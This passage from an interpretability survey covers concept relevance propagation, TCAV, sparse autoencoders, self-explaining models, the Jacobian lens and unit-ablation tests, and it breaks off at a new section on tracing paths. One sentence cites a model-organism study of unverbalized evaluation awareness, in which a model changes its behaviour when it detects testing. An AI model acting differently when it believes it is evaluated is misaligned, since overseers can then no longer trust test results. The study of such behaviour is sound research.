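Concept relevance propagation adds a step at a chosen layer, where it sets the relevance of every feature map except one to zero before continuing to the pixels. The heat map then shows only the part of the prediction that passed through that feature map. To find out what the feature map detects, Achtibat and colleagues search a dataset for the images in which it has the highest relevance for a chosen class, and crop or mask them to the relevant parts.

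They used this on a photograph that a version of VGG16 classified as a safe. The ordinary heat map highlighted a horizontal band containing a watermark. Images chosen by activation suggested that the most relevant filters in that band detect white strokes. Images chosen by relevance were more specific and showed that the network mainly uses these filters to detect white strokes in written characters.

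Achtibat and colleagues then searched for other classes that rely on one of these filters, number 361. They found similar watermarks in photographs of whistles, mops, screws, mosquito nets and can openers. The network had learned to use the watermarks as evidence for all these classes. When they set the 20 most relevant filters in the band to zero, the network still recognised the safe, so the watermark had contributed to the prediction but was not necessary for it.

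Relevance can also distinguish units that would otherwise get the same name. Four filters in another layer respond to buttons or keys on laptops and remote controls. The two filters for round buttons had positive relevance for "remote control" and the filter for keyboard layouts had negative relevance, while the signs were roughly reversed for "laptop". Someone who looked only at which images activate the filters might have merged them into one "button" concept and missed what separates the two classes.

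Achtibat and colleagues tested whether such explanations help non-experts. They trained one classifier to rely on a thick black border around the image and another not to. Participants saw explanations of images with the border and had to say whether the border had affected the prediction. A separate group of 25 people saw each method's explanations.

| Explanation shown | Correct when the border mattered | Correct when it did not |
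|---|---|---|
| Concept relevance propagation with example images | 89.1% | 72.6% |
| Grad-CAM | 74.9% | 52.6% |
| Integrated gradients | 53.7% | 49.7% |

The group that saw integrated gradients did little better than guessing but reported the highest confidence, about 77%. Participants rated the concept explanations the least clear, although those explanations led to the most correct answers. How clear an explanation seems is therefore a poor measure of how well it works. The task was easier than most real investigations, however, because participants already knew which flaw to look for.

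### Starting from a concept

A researcher can also start with a concept, such as "striped", and measure its influence on a class, such as "zebra", rather than finding influential units first and then naming them. *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues, 2017) describes one version of this method, called testing with concept activation vectors (TCAV).

The user collects pictures of the concept and a set of random pictures, and runs both through the network up to a chosen layer. The user then trains a linear classifier to separate the two sets of activations. The concept activation vector $v$ is the unit vector perpendicular to the classifier's boundary, pointing towards the concept's side.

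The next step is to measure how fast the logit $S_k$ of class $k$ rises as the activations move along $v$. This is a directional derivative, and it equals a weighted sum of the derivatives for the separate units:

$$D_v(x)=\sum_j v_j\,\frac{\partial S_k}{\partial z_j}\big(h(x)\big)$$

Averaging this derivative over the photographs of a class would give the internal influence of the direction $v$. Kim and colleagues instead report the fraction of photographs for which the derivative is positive. This TCAV score is easy to interpret, since 0.9 means moving towards the concept would raise the class score on 90% of the photographs. But it doesn't measure the size of the effect. If the derivatives on four zebra photographs are 0.01, 0.01, 0.01 and −5, the TCAV score is 0.75, although the average derivative is about −1.24.

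Even a meaningless set of pictures produces a vector, so Kim and colleagues added a significance test. A random direction is about as likely to raise the class score as to lower it, so the TCAV score should average about 0.5 over many random directions. They typically train 500 vectors for a concept, each with a different set of random pictures, and use a t-test to check whether the average score differs from 0.5. At one layer of the image classifier GoogLeNet, "dotted" had a high score for zebras but failed this test. At the layers that passed, "striped" was always the most important concept.

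They also tested TCAV in an experiment where they could check its answers. They printed captions on photographs of zebras, cabs and cucumbers, and trained four networks, each on a version with a different share of wrong captions. Each network's accuracy on photographs without captions showed how much it relied on the picture. For cabs, all four relied mainly on the picture. For cucumbers, how much a network relied on the picture depended on the captions it was trained with. The TCAV scores followed this pattern closely.

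Then 50 people looked at saliency maps for two of the networks and rated how important the picture and the caption had been. They chose the right answer only 52% of the time, when guessing would give 50%, and were about as likely to be very confident when wrong as when right. This is strong evidence against relying on those maps for this question. But nobody did the same task with TCAV scores, so it doesn't show how much better people would do with those scores.

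TCAV has several weaknesses:

- The example pictures determine the concept, and they may contain more than the user intended. When Kim and colleagues used a vector for "CEO" to sort pictures of stripes, the closest matches were pinstripes, which suggests that the vector partly represents suits.
- Related concepts have overlapping vectors. A vector for "brown hair" will probably also point towards "black hair". Kim and colleagues deal with this by training the classifier on one concept against the other, which turns it into a comparative question about concepts.
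- A significant score can still be unimportant. With 500 vectors, even an average of 0.52 may be reliably different from 0.5.
- The direction that best separates two sets of pictures may not be the direction in which the concept changes the activations.

An example with two units shows the last problem. Suppose that adding the concept to a photograph raises $z_1$ by 1 and leaves $z_2$ unchanged. Suppose also that brightness adds an amount that varies widely between photographs but is the same for both units. The classifier can cancel the brightness by using $z_1-z_2$, so the vector points along $(1,-1)$. If the class score is $z_1+z_2$, its derivative along this vector is 0, even though adding the concept would raise the score by 1.

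TCAV also can't reveal a concept that nobody thought to test. A user could have tested "watermark" on the class "safe", but would first have needed a reason to suspect it.

### Units with several meanings

Many units don't have a single meaning, which is the biggest objection to naming them individually. *Feature Visualization* describes a unit that responds to cats, foxes and car bodies. If that unit ranked high for "sports car", the dataset images that activate it most might all be of cats.

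Filter 361 detects a single pattern, thin light strokes, which the network uses for different purposes in different classes. Watermarks, a puma's whiskers and a spider's web are all made of such strokes. By contrast, no similar description covers both cats and car bodies.

For both kinds of unit, it helps to take the example images only from the distribution of interest. Photographs of sports cars, for example, will show what a unit responds to in sports cars. The unit's other meanings still matter if someone plans to change the network. Achtibat and colleagues warn that removing filter 361 to stop the network using watermarks could make it worse at recognising pumas.

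The superposition hypothesis is one explanation for why a unit can have unrelated meanings. *J-Space* (2026), a community article on interpretability, describes it as the idea that a model represents more features than it has dimensions. A network with two units can represent three features if each feature has its own direction, meaning its own mixture of the two activations. The features interfere when several are present, but this matters little if most inputs contain only one or two. On this view, a unit has several meanings because it contributes to several directions, so researchers should name the directions rather than the units.

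### Sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder is a small network that tries to find these directions without being told what they represent. It takes the activations $h$ of one layer, converts them into a much longer list of feature activations $a$, and then uses that list to rebuild the original activations:

$$a=\mathrm{ReLU}(W_e h+b_e),\qquad \hat h=W_d\,a+b_d$$

Training penalises reconstruction error and the use of many features at once. As a result, only a few features are active on any input, and each is more likely to have a meaning a person can recognise. Column $k$ of $W_d$ is the direction $d_k$ that feature $k$ adds to the layer.

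Computing the influence of a feature takes little extra work. The reconstruction is never perfect, so we write the true activations as

$$h=b_d+\sum_k a_k d_k+e$$

where $e$ is the reconstruction error. Keeping $e$ and the other features fixed, the derivative of the quantity of interest with respect to feature $k$ is

$$\frac{\partial g}{\partial a_k}=\sum_j d_{kj}\,\frac{\partial g}{\partial z_j}$$

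This is the directional derivative from TCAV, except that the direction comes from the autoencoder instead of the user. One backward pass gives the derivatives for the units, and multiplying them by $W_d$ gives the influence of every feature. We can average a feature's influence over the distribution of interest as before, and multiplying the influence by $a_k$ gives the feature's gradient × activation. Researchers also use these scores to build circuits from learned features.

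Suppose a layer has two units and an autoencoder finds three features with the directions in the table. The derivative of the "sports car" logit minus the "convertible" logit is 2 with respect to the first unit and −1 with respect to the second.

| Feature | Direction | Influence |
|---|---|---|
| Roof | (1, 0) | 2 |
| Wheel | (0, 1) | −1 |
| Headlight | (0.6, 0.8) | 0.6 × 2 − 0.8 × 1 = 0.4 |

Roofs and headlights both activate the first unit, so its influence of 2 does not show which of them matters. The influences of the features show that it is mainly roofs.

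However, the result depends on the autoencoder being right. Two autoencoders could reconstruct the layer equally well using different directions, and so give different influences. Part of the network's computation may also depend on the error $e$, which isn't broken down into features. Dropping $e$ would hide this by replacing the real activations with approximate ones. Ranking $e$ alongside the features at least shows how much of the answer remains unexplained.

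The features also need labels, and there are too many for people to label by hand. *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2026) used autoencoders for the language model Llama 3.1 8B that have about 131,000 features per layer, 32 times the width of the layer. A language model labeled each feature based on examples of text that activated it.

Li and colleagues measured how well such labels predict what the features do. They gave another model only a feature's label and had it predict how strongly the feature would respond to each token of a text. On features held out for testing, the correlation between predicted and actual activations averaged 0.43, so typical labels describe a feature's behaviour only roughly.

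Some labels are wrong. One feature responded to phrases such as "rather than" and "not", but its label described technical terms about computation. In 100 cases where a newly written description had nothing in common with the existing label, Li and colleagues traced 43.5% to the label being vague or incorrect. They examined only cases of complete disagreement, so this figure isn't the error rate for labels in general. But readers of an explanation built from these features should check the texts that activate the important ones instead of trusting their labels.

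Learned features are not always necessary either. Arora and colleagues' result on singular and plural verbs shows that a short list of ordinary neurons can be enough to account for a behaviour, even if some of the neurons are hard to name.

### Models that describe their own internals

To get better descriptions, Li and colleagues trained language models to write them. They kept the model under study fixed and trained either a copy of it or a different model as the explainer. They inserted a feature's direction into the explainer's input as if it were a word's embedding, asked what kind of text activates the feature, and trained the explainer to produce the feature's existing label. They then tested the explainer on features it had not seen.

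The table shows the results for features of Llama 3.1 8B. A language model rated each description's similarity to the existing label from 0 to 100. The last column gives the correlation between the activations predicted from the description and the actual activations.

| Source of the description | Similarity to the label | Correlation with activations |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, trained | 76.2 | 0.45 |
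| Llama 3.1 70B, trained | 74.1 | 0.45 |
| Qwen3 8B, trained | 70.3 | 0.41 |
| Label of the most similar training feature | 58.5 | 0.34 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, untrained, best of five attempts | 40.1 | 0.36 |
| Existing label | 100 | 0.43 |

The trained copy predicted activations slightly better than the labels it had learned from, perhaps because training on many labels averages out some of their mistakes. It reached 71% of its final similarity score with only 0.8% of the training features.

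Having activations similar to those of the model under study seems to help an explainer make sense of the inserted direction. Using the same model is one way to get similar activations, but a close relative can do as well or better. As explainers for Llama 3.1 8B, the older Llama 3 8B and a version trained to follow instructions scored 77.0 and 77.1 on similarity, as high as the model itself. With Gemma 2 9B as the model under study, its instruction-following version scored 57.1 and a copy of the model itself only 43.5. Li and colleagues conclude that models have privileged access to their own computations, which lets them explain themselves better than other models can, but these results support the weaker claim about similar activations.

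Two other experiments come closer to questions about influence. Li and colleagues trained explainers to predict what Qwen3 8B would write after activation patching, for example after an activation from "Rome is the capital of" replaced one from "Paris is the capital of". They also trained explainers to predict how the model's answer to a multiple-choice question would change if a hint such as "Hint: B" were removed. The percentages count a prediction as correct only if it was right about both whether the output changed and what it became.

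| Explainer | Activation patching | Removing the hint |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 8B, trained | 64.0% | 83.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, trained | 54.1% | 58.1% |
| Qwen3 8B, untrained | 5.0% | 8.9% |

The poor results without training are a reason not to simply ask a model why it gave an answer. Without it, Qwen3 8B predicted that the hint would make a difference in only 8.6% of cases, although Li and colleagues had chosen the questions so that the hint made a difference in about half.

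Even the trained explainer wrongly predicted the result of patching in more than a third of cases, although the test used short factual sentences with a single replacement. Anyone with access to the model can easily run the replacement and get the true result. Such explainers are therefore more useful for suggesting which of many units to examine than for settling what a unit does. Li and colleagues likewise recommend checking the descriptions with more rigorous methods when the stakes are high.

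### Naming directions by the words they lead to

Gurnee and colleagues (2026) use the model's own vocabulary as the list of names instead of written descriptions. Their method, the Jacobian lens (*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*), relies on averaged derivatives, so it is closely related to internal influence.

In a language model, each token has a list of activations called the residual stream, which every layer reads and adds to. After the last layer, a matrix $W_U$ turns the residual stream into a logit for every token in the vocabulary. For each layer $\ell$, Gurnee and colleagues calculate how a small change in the residual stream $h_{\ell,t}$ at position $t$ affects the final residual stream at the same position or a later one, $t'$. They average the result over positions and 1,000 prompts:

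$$J_\ell=\mathbb{E}_{t,\;t'\ge t,\;\text{prompt}}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\right]$$

Each row of $W_U J_\ell$ corresponds to one vocabulary token. If we ignore the normalisation step before the logits, the row's entries are the internal influences of the layer's units on that token's logit, with ordinary text as the distribution of interest. To interpret the activations on a new prompt, the lens multiplies them by these rows and lists the tokens with the highest scores. This resembles gradient × activation, but uses an average gradient instead of the one for the current prompt. The average captures what a direction generally tends to make the model output, but omits how the model uses that direction in a particular sentence.

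*J-Space* gives an example with a small open model, Gemma 3 4B, and the prompt "FACT: the animal that spins webs has". To continue with "eight legs", the model has to identify the animal, which the prompt doesn't name. The Jacobian lens ranked "Spiders" first at layers 22 to 24 of 34. The logit lens, an older method that applies $W_U$ to the residual stream without the average derivative, showed "spider" only after layer 26.

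Researchers can also use the lens to label a direction they found in some other way. *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space* (2026) does this by listing the tokens whose rows match the direction most and least.

Gurnee and colleagues checked these names by changing the activations. When they swapped the "spider" direction for the "ant" direction in Claude Sonnet 4.5, its answer to a question about the number of legs changed from 8 to 6. *J-Space* also reports a larger test, in which 76 of 192 swaps produced the answer that matched the new concept. Doubling the strength of the swap raised this to 101.

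In another experiment, the researchers split the model's representation of a concept into a part built from a few lens directions, which made up only 6–7% of the representation's variance, and a remainder. They then asked the model to think of something in a category, such as a sport, and replaced one of the two parts with the matching part for a different item before the model answered. The new item was among the model's five most likely answers in 59% of trials when they replaced the first part, and in 5% when they replaced the remainder.

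The remainder may still affect other behaviour. Claude named García Márquez when given a Spanish passage and asked for a famous author who wrote in the same language. After the researchers replaced the "Spanish" direction with the "French" one, it named Victor Hugo. But when asked to continue the passage after the same replacement, it still wrote in Spanish. It must also have used information about the language that the replacement did not change, so a direction named "Spanish" doesn't necessarily contain all of the network's information about the text's language.

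The lens also covers only concepts that match a single token, and its output is mostly unreadable in roughly the first third of the layers. A researcher has to decide which words count as evidence. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) reports a test of whether the lens could predict, at the start of a model's reply, that the model would write a particular marker. The median AUC (0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect) over four benchmarks was 0.531 with the standard set of words and 0.717 with an extended set. On one benchmark, even the extended set scored only 0.516.

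## Testing the answer by removing units

An influence score describes the effect of a small change in a unit's activation. To check whether the top-ranked units matter, researchers make a large change by switching units off, then run the network again. The removal test switches off only the top-ranked units. If they matter, the quantity of interest should change. The retention test switches off every other unit in the layer instead. If the top-ranked units are enough on their own, the quantity should stay about the same.

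Let $M$ be a list with a 1 for each named unit and a 0 for every other unit in the layer. With $\odot$ for multiplying two lists entry by entry, the two tests compute

$$\text{removal: } g\big(h(x)\odot(1-M)\big),\qquad \text{retention: } g\big(h(x)\odot M\big)$$

and compare the result with the full network's $g(h(x))$. A unit can pass one test and fail the other. Suppose two units both have an activation of 1, and we name only $z_1$:

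| Output | Full network | Without $z_1$ | With only $z_1$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| $z_1+z_2$ | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| $\max(z_1,z_2)$ | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| $\min(z_1,z_2)$ | 1 | 0 | 0 |

In the second row, either unit can produce the output alone, so removing $z_1$ makes no difference. In the third row, the output needs both units, so $z_1$ passes the removal test but fails the retention test.

### Removing units in order of influence

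Leino and colleagues ran the removal test on VGG16 with photographs from five randomly chosen ImageNet classes. They ranked the units of the first fully connected layer by internal influence, set them to zero in that order, and recorded how far the output for the predicted class fell. For comparison, they also ranked the input pixels by integrated gradients and removed them in order.

They made each ranking both separately for each photograph and as an average over the class. If the class ranking works nearly as well as the one made for the individual photograph, the same units probably matter across the class. The two curves were very close for hidden units, but the class ranking did noticeably worse for pixels. This is good evidence that rankings of units carry over between photographs, since each pair of curves uses the same layer and score.

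The output also fell faster when they removed units than when they removed pixels, but this comparison is uneven. One percent of the fully connected layer is 41 units that each combine evidence from the whole image, while one percent of a 224 × 224 colour image is about 1,500 raw numbers, and the two rankings use different scores. The faster drop may therefore be due more to the layer than to the influence measure. When Dhamdhere and colleagues compared scores on the same hidden layers of Inception, removing the most influential filters rarely changed the prediction.

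The experiment also has no curve for units removed in random order. Removing any large set of units does some damage, so we can't tell how much of the fall is due to the ranking.

### Comparing with other sets of units

Newer work includes this control. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, tested five language models on six tasks. For each task they looked for a circuit, a subset of the model's parts that produces the behaviour. They searched first among large components and then among single neurons. The large components were attention heads, which pass information between tokens, and MLP blocks, the layers of ordinary neurons between the attention layers.

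They took the top-scoring 10% of units for each of 1,000 examples, and kept the units that appeared for at least half of the examples. On 200 other examples, they set this circuit to zero and measured the model's accuracy. They then did the same with a random set of the same size and the same mix of parts, drawn from the rest of the model. Their measure of necessity is the extra accuracy lost:

$$\text{necessity}=\frac{\text{accuracy without the random set}-\text{accuracy without the circuit}}{\text{accuracy of the full model}}$$

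If the full model scores 90%, removing the random set leaves 80% and removing the circuit leaves 20%, the necessity is 0.67.

A circuit can pass this test just because every task depends on it, so Li and Subramani also removed the circuits of the other five tasks. The table gives their results for a score based on integrated gradients.

| | Components | Neurons |
|---|---|---|
| Share of one example's top units that belong to the task's circuit (median) | 88.6% | 3.9% |
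| Extra accuracy lost by removing the task's own circuit instead of another task's | 0.7 points | 29.4 points |

Nearly the same components came up for every example of a task, but they weren't specific to that task. The neurons were much more specific, though few recurred from one example to the next. Recurring units weren't always important. On a task with logical expressions, removing the recurring components did little more harm than removing random ones.

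In VGG16, the class rankings closely match the single-photograph rankings, but this is evidence only of consistency. Leino and colleagues took the steep fall in output as a sign that the units were specific to their class. To test that directly, they would have had to remove the units for one class and measure the effect on another.

### Class experts

Their retention test, on the same layer of 4,096 units, gives better evidence of whether the units can distinguish a class from others. For each class, Leino and colleagues averaged every unit's influence on that class's softmax output over photographs of the class. They kept the $\alpha$ units with the highest positive influence and the $\beta$ units with the most negative influence, and set the rest to zero. Keeping the negative units is useful because they can help the network reject photographs of other things.

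The reduced network still chooses among all the ImageNet classes, but it is scored only on whether it chooses the class in question. Recall is the share of the class's photographs that it recognises, and precision is the share of the photographs it assigns to the class that belong there. Leino and colleagues call the reduced network a class expert if its recall is better than the full network's and its precision is comparable or better. The table gives the recall for five randomly chosen classes.

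| Class | Full network | Expert chosen by influence | Expert chosen by activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chainsaw | 0.14 | 0.71 | 0.21 |
| Bonnet | 0.62 | 0.92 | 0.77 |
| Park bench | 0.52 | 0.71 | 0.63 |
| Sloth bear | 0.36 | 0.75 | 0.44 |
| Pelican | 0.65 | 0.95 | 0.79 |

Precision was 1.0 in every case. The best experts used no more than about a quarter of the units, and as few as 1% were enough to match the full network. Experts chosen by average activation needed at least half of the units to match it, and those with about 1% of the units recognised nothing.

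For one class, Leino and colleagues also published results for a grid of values of $\alpha$ and $\beta$. They used the F1 score, which combines precision and recall and is 1 when both are perfect.

| Positive units kept ($\alpha$) | Negative units kept ($\beta$) | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| 2,048 | 2,048 (the whole layer) | 0.685 |
| 16 | 0 | 0.759 |
| 32 | 0 | 0.837 |
| 1,024 | 0 | 0.648 |
| 64 | 64 | 0.912 |
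| 512 | 512 | 0.944 |
| 16 | 512 | 0 |

Sixteen units alone did better than the whole layer. But the balance between positive and negative units also controls how readily the expert accepts a photograph as showing the class. With 16 positive and 512 negative units, it never recognised the class. With 1,024 positive units and no negative ones, its score fell again, presumably because it accepted many photographs of other things.

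Part of the gain may therefore come from a change of threshold. The full network recognised only 14% of the chainsaws but made no false identifications, so its threshold for that class was effectively very high. Adding a constant to the "chainsaw" logit would also have raised its recall, but Leino and colleagues did not compare their experts with this simpler method. A change of threshold is less likely to explain why influence did better than activation, since they also reported the best recall they could get from activation.

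Another weakness is how they chose $\alpha$ and $\beta$. They tried many values, kept those with the best recall, and don't mention using separate photographs for the final measurement. The published grid alone has 156 combinations, and the best of 156 results will usually be better than the same combination would achieve on new photographs. If a class has 50 test photographs, a recall near 0.7 has a standard error of about 0.065. Choosing the best result can't plausibly explain a rise from 0.14 to 0.71, but it makes the gap between 0.63 and 0.71 for park benches much less certain.

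### Outperforming the original network

The chainsaw expert is useful for finding chainsaws, but it isn't a faithful copy of VGG16. Its recall is 57 percentage points higher, so it must disagree with the full network on at least 57% of the chainsaw photographs. When VGG16 misses a chainsaw that the expert recognises, the cause may lie in the units that the expert leaves out.

The improvement does show that the layer contained enough information to recognise most of the chainsaws, and that the other units were interfering with recognition. But the original question was about what the network did with its units, rather than what it could do with them.

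A faithful copy has to make the same mistakes as the full network, not just match its overall performance. Two networks could each recognise 14% of the chainsaws but in entirely different photographs, so it's better to compare their answers photograph by photograph, or to check how closely their values for the quantity of interest agree.

*Better Behavioral Prediction, More Faithful Model Ablations?* (2026) gives an example of this problem from outside image recognition. It tests models that predict sequences of choices generated by a known process. The neural models could predict well from incomplete histories, but when rewards were altered, their predictions could change differently from the true process. In some cases, a simpler model predicted less accurately but matched the true process's response to altered rewards more closely.

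### What to put in a unit's place

Removing a unit means replacing its activation with another value, and the choice of value affects the result. Suppose a unit has an average activation of 10 over all photographs and 12 on a photograph of a sports car, and each unit of activation adds 3 to the "sports car" score. Setting the activation to 0 removes the unit's entire contribution and lowers the score by 36. Setting it to the average lowers the score by only 6, because this removes just the part of the contribution that comes from the activation being above average.

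*Optimal ablation for interpretability* (2024) compares several replacements, including these four:

| Replacement | New activation | Main problem |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0 | the unit may rarely be 0 in normal use |
| Mean | the unit's average over many inputs | the average may be a value that never occurs |
| Resampled | the unit's value on another, randomly chosen input | the value may not fit with those of the other units |
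| Optimal | the constant that does the least damage to the model's performance | someone has to search for it |

An unusual value can make later layers malfunction, so the output may change even if the network did not use the information in the unit. Zero is less unusual in VGG16 than in many networks because its developers trained the fully connected layers with dropout, which sets a random half of the units to zero at each training step. This training prepares later layers for missing units, but not for an expert with 99% of the layer switched off.

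Mean replacement only partly avoids this problem. Suppose a unit is 4 on half of the inputs and 0 on the other half, and the next layer computes $\max(z-3,0)$. When the unit is 4, the output is 1. Replacing the activation with its mean of 2, a value the unit never takes, reduces the output to 0. A resampled activation is 4 half of the time, so the output averages 0.5. But resampling, like quantitative input influence, can still create unrealistic combinations.

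The choice of replacement value affects how many units a researcher has to keep. *Extracting Interpretable Task-Specific Circuits from Large Language Models for Faster Inference* (2024) reports that a reduced model needed more components to perform well when the removed ones were set to zero than when they were set to their means. Resampling can be stricter still. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) uses mean replacement but explains that if a unit is irrelevant, any value it takes on ordinary text should work equally well. This condition was much harder to meet in early experiments. A circuit that passes with mean replacement may therefore omit units that matter.

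The choice of replacement value matters less for some conclusions. When Li and Subramani repeated their removal tests with means instead of zeros, the losses in accuracy had a correlation of 0.97 with the original losses for components, and 0.80 or 0.86 for neurons, depending on the score used to select them. Their conclusions about consistency and specificity stayed the same. But these comparisons are between whole circuits, so the effect of removing a single unit could still vary a lot with the replacement value.

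The safest approach is to try more than one replacement. *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers* (2026) does this for fixed sets of attention heads, measuring the effect of removing them and of patching their activations in two directions. This gives a range of effects, without assuming that one set of heads is the right answer under every method.

### Units that compensate for one another

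Even with a well-chosen replacement value, removing a unit can give a misleading result if other units change in response. Suppose the output is $p+b$, where $p=1$ and a later unit computes $b=\max(0.8-p,\ 0)$. In the full network, $b$ is 0 and the output is 1. Removing $p$ raises $b$ to 0.8, so the output falls by only 0.2. Removing $b$ alone changes nothing, but removing both lowers the output to 0. Gradient × activation gives $p$ a score of 1, which correctly describes its role in the intact network but looks five times too high when compared with the drop of 0.2.

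*The Hydra Effect* (2023) describes this behaviour in language models. When the researchers disabled one attention layer, another layer compensated, even in models trained without dropout, which might have taught them to cope with missing units. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) found compensation in models of different sizes and families, but it was incomplete, so removing an attention head usually still had a small effect.

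Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, give an example from GPT-2 small. After "Mary and John went to the store; John gave a drink to", the model should write "Mary". Three attention heads contribute heavily to producing the name. Removing them reduces the difference between the logits of the right and wrong names by only 0.28, from 2.57, because eight backup heads take over. Removing the backup heads as well reduces the difference by 1.9 times the sum of the reductions from removing each head alone.

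To find such backups, Gong and colleagues measure the effect of removing each unit twice, once in the intact model and once after removing a chosen set $S$. A unit's score is the growth in its effect:

$$\text{comp}_u(S)=\mathcal{E}(\delta z_{u\mid S})-\mathcal{E}(\delta z_u)$$

Here $\delta z_u$ is the change in the logits from removing unit $u$ alone, $\delta z_{u\mid S}$ is the change from removing $u$ after removing $S$, and $\mathcal{E}$ measures the size of the change. In the small example, removing $p$ first increases the effect of $b$ from 0 to 0.8.

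No score computed for one unit at a time in the intact network can reliably identify a backup. Suppose the example had a third unit, $c$, that is always 0, so that the output is $p+b+c$. Before $p$ is removed, $b$ and $c$ both have an activation of 0, a derivative of 1 and no effect when removed, but only $b$ is a backup. Gong and colleagues prove that this can happen, and their result also applies to internal influence.

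In a test on GPT-2, the new score identified the eight known backups with an AUC of 0.941, compared with 0.665 for the best score from the intact model. Removing other sets of three heads that did similar damage lowered the AUC to about 0.40, no better than chance, so the method depends on already knowing which main heads to remove. It also requires two runs of the model for each candidate.

In the VGG16 experiments, all the removed units were in the same layer, so removing one couldn't change the activations of the others, though it could change activations in later layers. Units in the same layer can still be redundant, as in $\max(z_1,z_2)$. Removing units cumulatively helps with this, because the output falls once all the redundant units are gone.

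Whether compensation is a problem depends on the question. Someone who wants to know what produced an answer should credit the main heads, not the inactive backups. But someone who plans to stop the behaviour by disabling parts of the network has to find both.

### Reducing bias amplification

Removing units can also improve a network. In *Feature-Wise Bias Amplification*, Leino, Black and colleagues (2018) used class experts on classifiers that predict the more common of two classes too often. They measured the bias as the share of cases the classifier assigns to that class minus the share that belong to it. For example, a VGG16 network trained on CelebA, a set of celebrity photographs, had to predict whether people had labelled a face "attractive". The more common label applied to 50.4% of the faces, but the network predicted it for about 58%, a bias of 7.7 percentage points.

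They traced part of such bias to weak features, which are only slightly informative about the class. With too little training data, gradient descent tends to give these features too much weight. If more of them point towards one class than the other, their errors add up in favour of that class.

To remove the weak features, they worked at the last hidden layer. The rest of the network is linear from there, so a unit's influence on the score is its weight. They kept the units with the most positive and most negative influence, choosing how many of each to minimise the bias without increasing the error on the training data. The table gives some of their results on test data.

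| Dataset | Bias before | Bias after | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA | 7.7% | 0.2% | 79.6% | 79.9% |
| CIFAR10 (birds and frogs) | 1.8% | 0.4% | 93.0% | 94.0% |
| Prostate | 47.3% | 10.0% | 52.7% | 90.2% |
| Smokers | 47.4% | 8.0% | 50.0% | 59.0% |
| Colon | 23.1% | 22.6% | 58.5% | 58.7% |
| PC/Mac | 1.6% | 1.4% | 89.0% | 88.0% |
| Synthetic | 24.1% | 23.6% | 74.9% | 74.8% |

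The first two rows describe deep networks, and the rest describe linear classifiers. The CelebA result is impressive because the bias almost disappeared without any loss of accuracy. The prostate classifier had predicted the same class for nearly every case, so its large gain in accuracy comes from fixing a model that had failed.

The synthetic data are a problem for the proposed explanation. Leino, Black and colleagues built this dataset with 1,000 weak features that all pointed towards one class, which is the flaw that experts are meant to correct. Yet the expert barely reduced the bias. A standard training penalty on large weights reduced the bias to 5.7%, though accuracy fell to 71.4%. They also didn't compare the experts with moving the cut-off between the two classes, which would be the simplest way to make a classifier predict one class less often.

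### Detecting memorised training data

Leino and Fredrikson (2019), in *Stolen Memories*, tested influence scores without removing any units, by using them to work out whether a given example was in a network's training data. One network had learned to recognise faces from a set that included a photograph of Tony Blair in front of a bright pink background. On new photographs of Blair, the most influential regions were on his face, but on the training photograph, the pink background was influential. A pink background doesn't help to recognise Blair in general, so its influence suggests that the network had memorised that photograph.

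Their method assumes access to the network's weights and to other data of the same kind, but not to any of the training data. It keeps the lower part $h$ of the network and trains a new upper part on the other data. Both upper parts then receive the same hidden units, so their influences are directly comparable. For an example with hidden activations $z_j$, the estimated log-odds that it was in the training data are

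$$\sum_j(\chi_j-\tilde\chi_j)\,z_j+(b-\tilde b)$$

where $\chi_j$ is the influence of unit $j$ in the original network, $\tilde\chi_j$ is its influence in the retrained one, and $b$ and $\tilde b$ are the two outputs when all the hidden activations are 0. The distribution of interest is the line from zero activations to the real ones, so that the products $\chi_j z_j$ add up to the change in output.

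Suppose the unit for a pink background has an activation of 3 and an influence of 0.5 in the original network and 0.1 in the retrained one. It adds (0.5 − 0.1) × 3 = 1.2 to the log-odds, which multiplies the odds of membership by about 3.3. The formula is approximately optimal for a linear model whose features are independent and normally distributed, but it is a heuristic for deep networks. Leino and Fredrikson trained a small additional network to combine the results from all the layers. They also tried a version that learns how to compare the two networks instead of subtracting.

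The table gives each method's accuracy on equal numbers of training and new examples, so random guessing would score 50%. The simplest method predicts that an example was in the training data if the network classifies it correctly. The output-based method is an earlier attack that uses only the network's predicted probabilities.

| Dataset | Correct or not | Output-based | Influence, subtracted | Influence, learned comparison |
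|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (digits) | 50.6% | 50.6% | 57.5% | 52.1% |
| Labeled Faces in the Wild | 58.2% | 59.7% | 61.8% | 61.9% |
| CIFAR10 | 66.6% | 68.4% | 68.6% | 70.9% |
| CIFAR100 | 83.1% | 84.7% | 84.7% | 87.2% |
| Adult (personal records) | 50.6% | 52.4% | 50.7% | 51.6% |

Most of the gains are small, and on Adult the output-based method did slightly better. The MNIST result is the most informative. That network was only 1.1 percentage points less accurate on new digits than on its training data, so its outputs revealed almost nothing about which digits it had seen. When Leino and Fredrikson counted only the learned version's most confident answers, it was right about at least 75% of the examples it identified as training data.

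Unlike removal, this test has a known right answer for every example, and the calculation doesn't depend on how the network behaves when a unit is missing. It shows that influences contain information about memorisation that the outputs don't, even in a network that generalises well. But it evaluates the influences of all the units together, so it can't confirm that any particular unit, such as the one for the pink background, was responsible for a prediction.

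## Tracing influence along paths through a language model

Ranking the units in each layer shows which ones matter, but not how they connect. For example, to continue "The boys behind the tree" with "run" instead of "runs", a language model has to carry the information that "boys" is plural past three words to the verb. The most influential unit in one layer might carry that information, while the most influential unit in a later layer responds to "tree". Connecting the top units across layers could then give a path that the network hardly uses.

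### Splitting influence into paths

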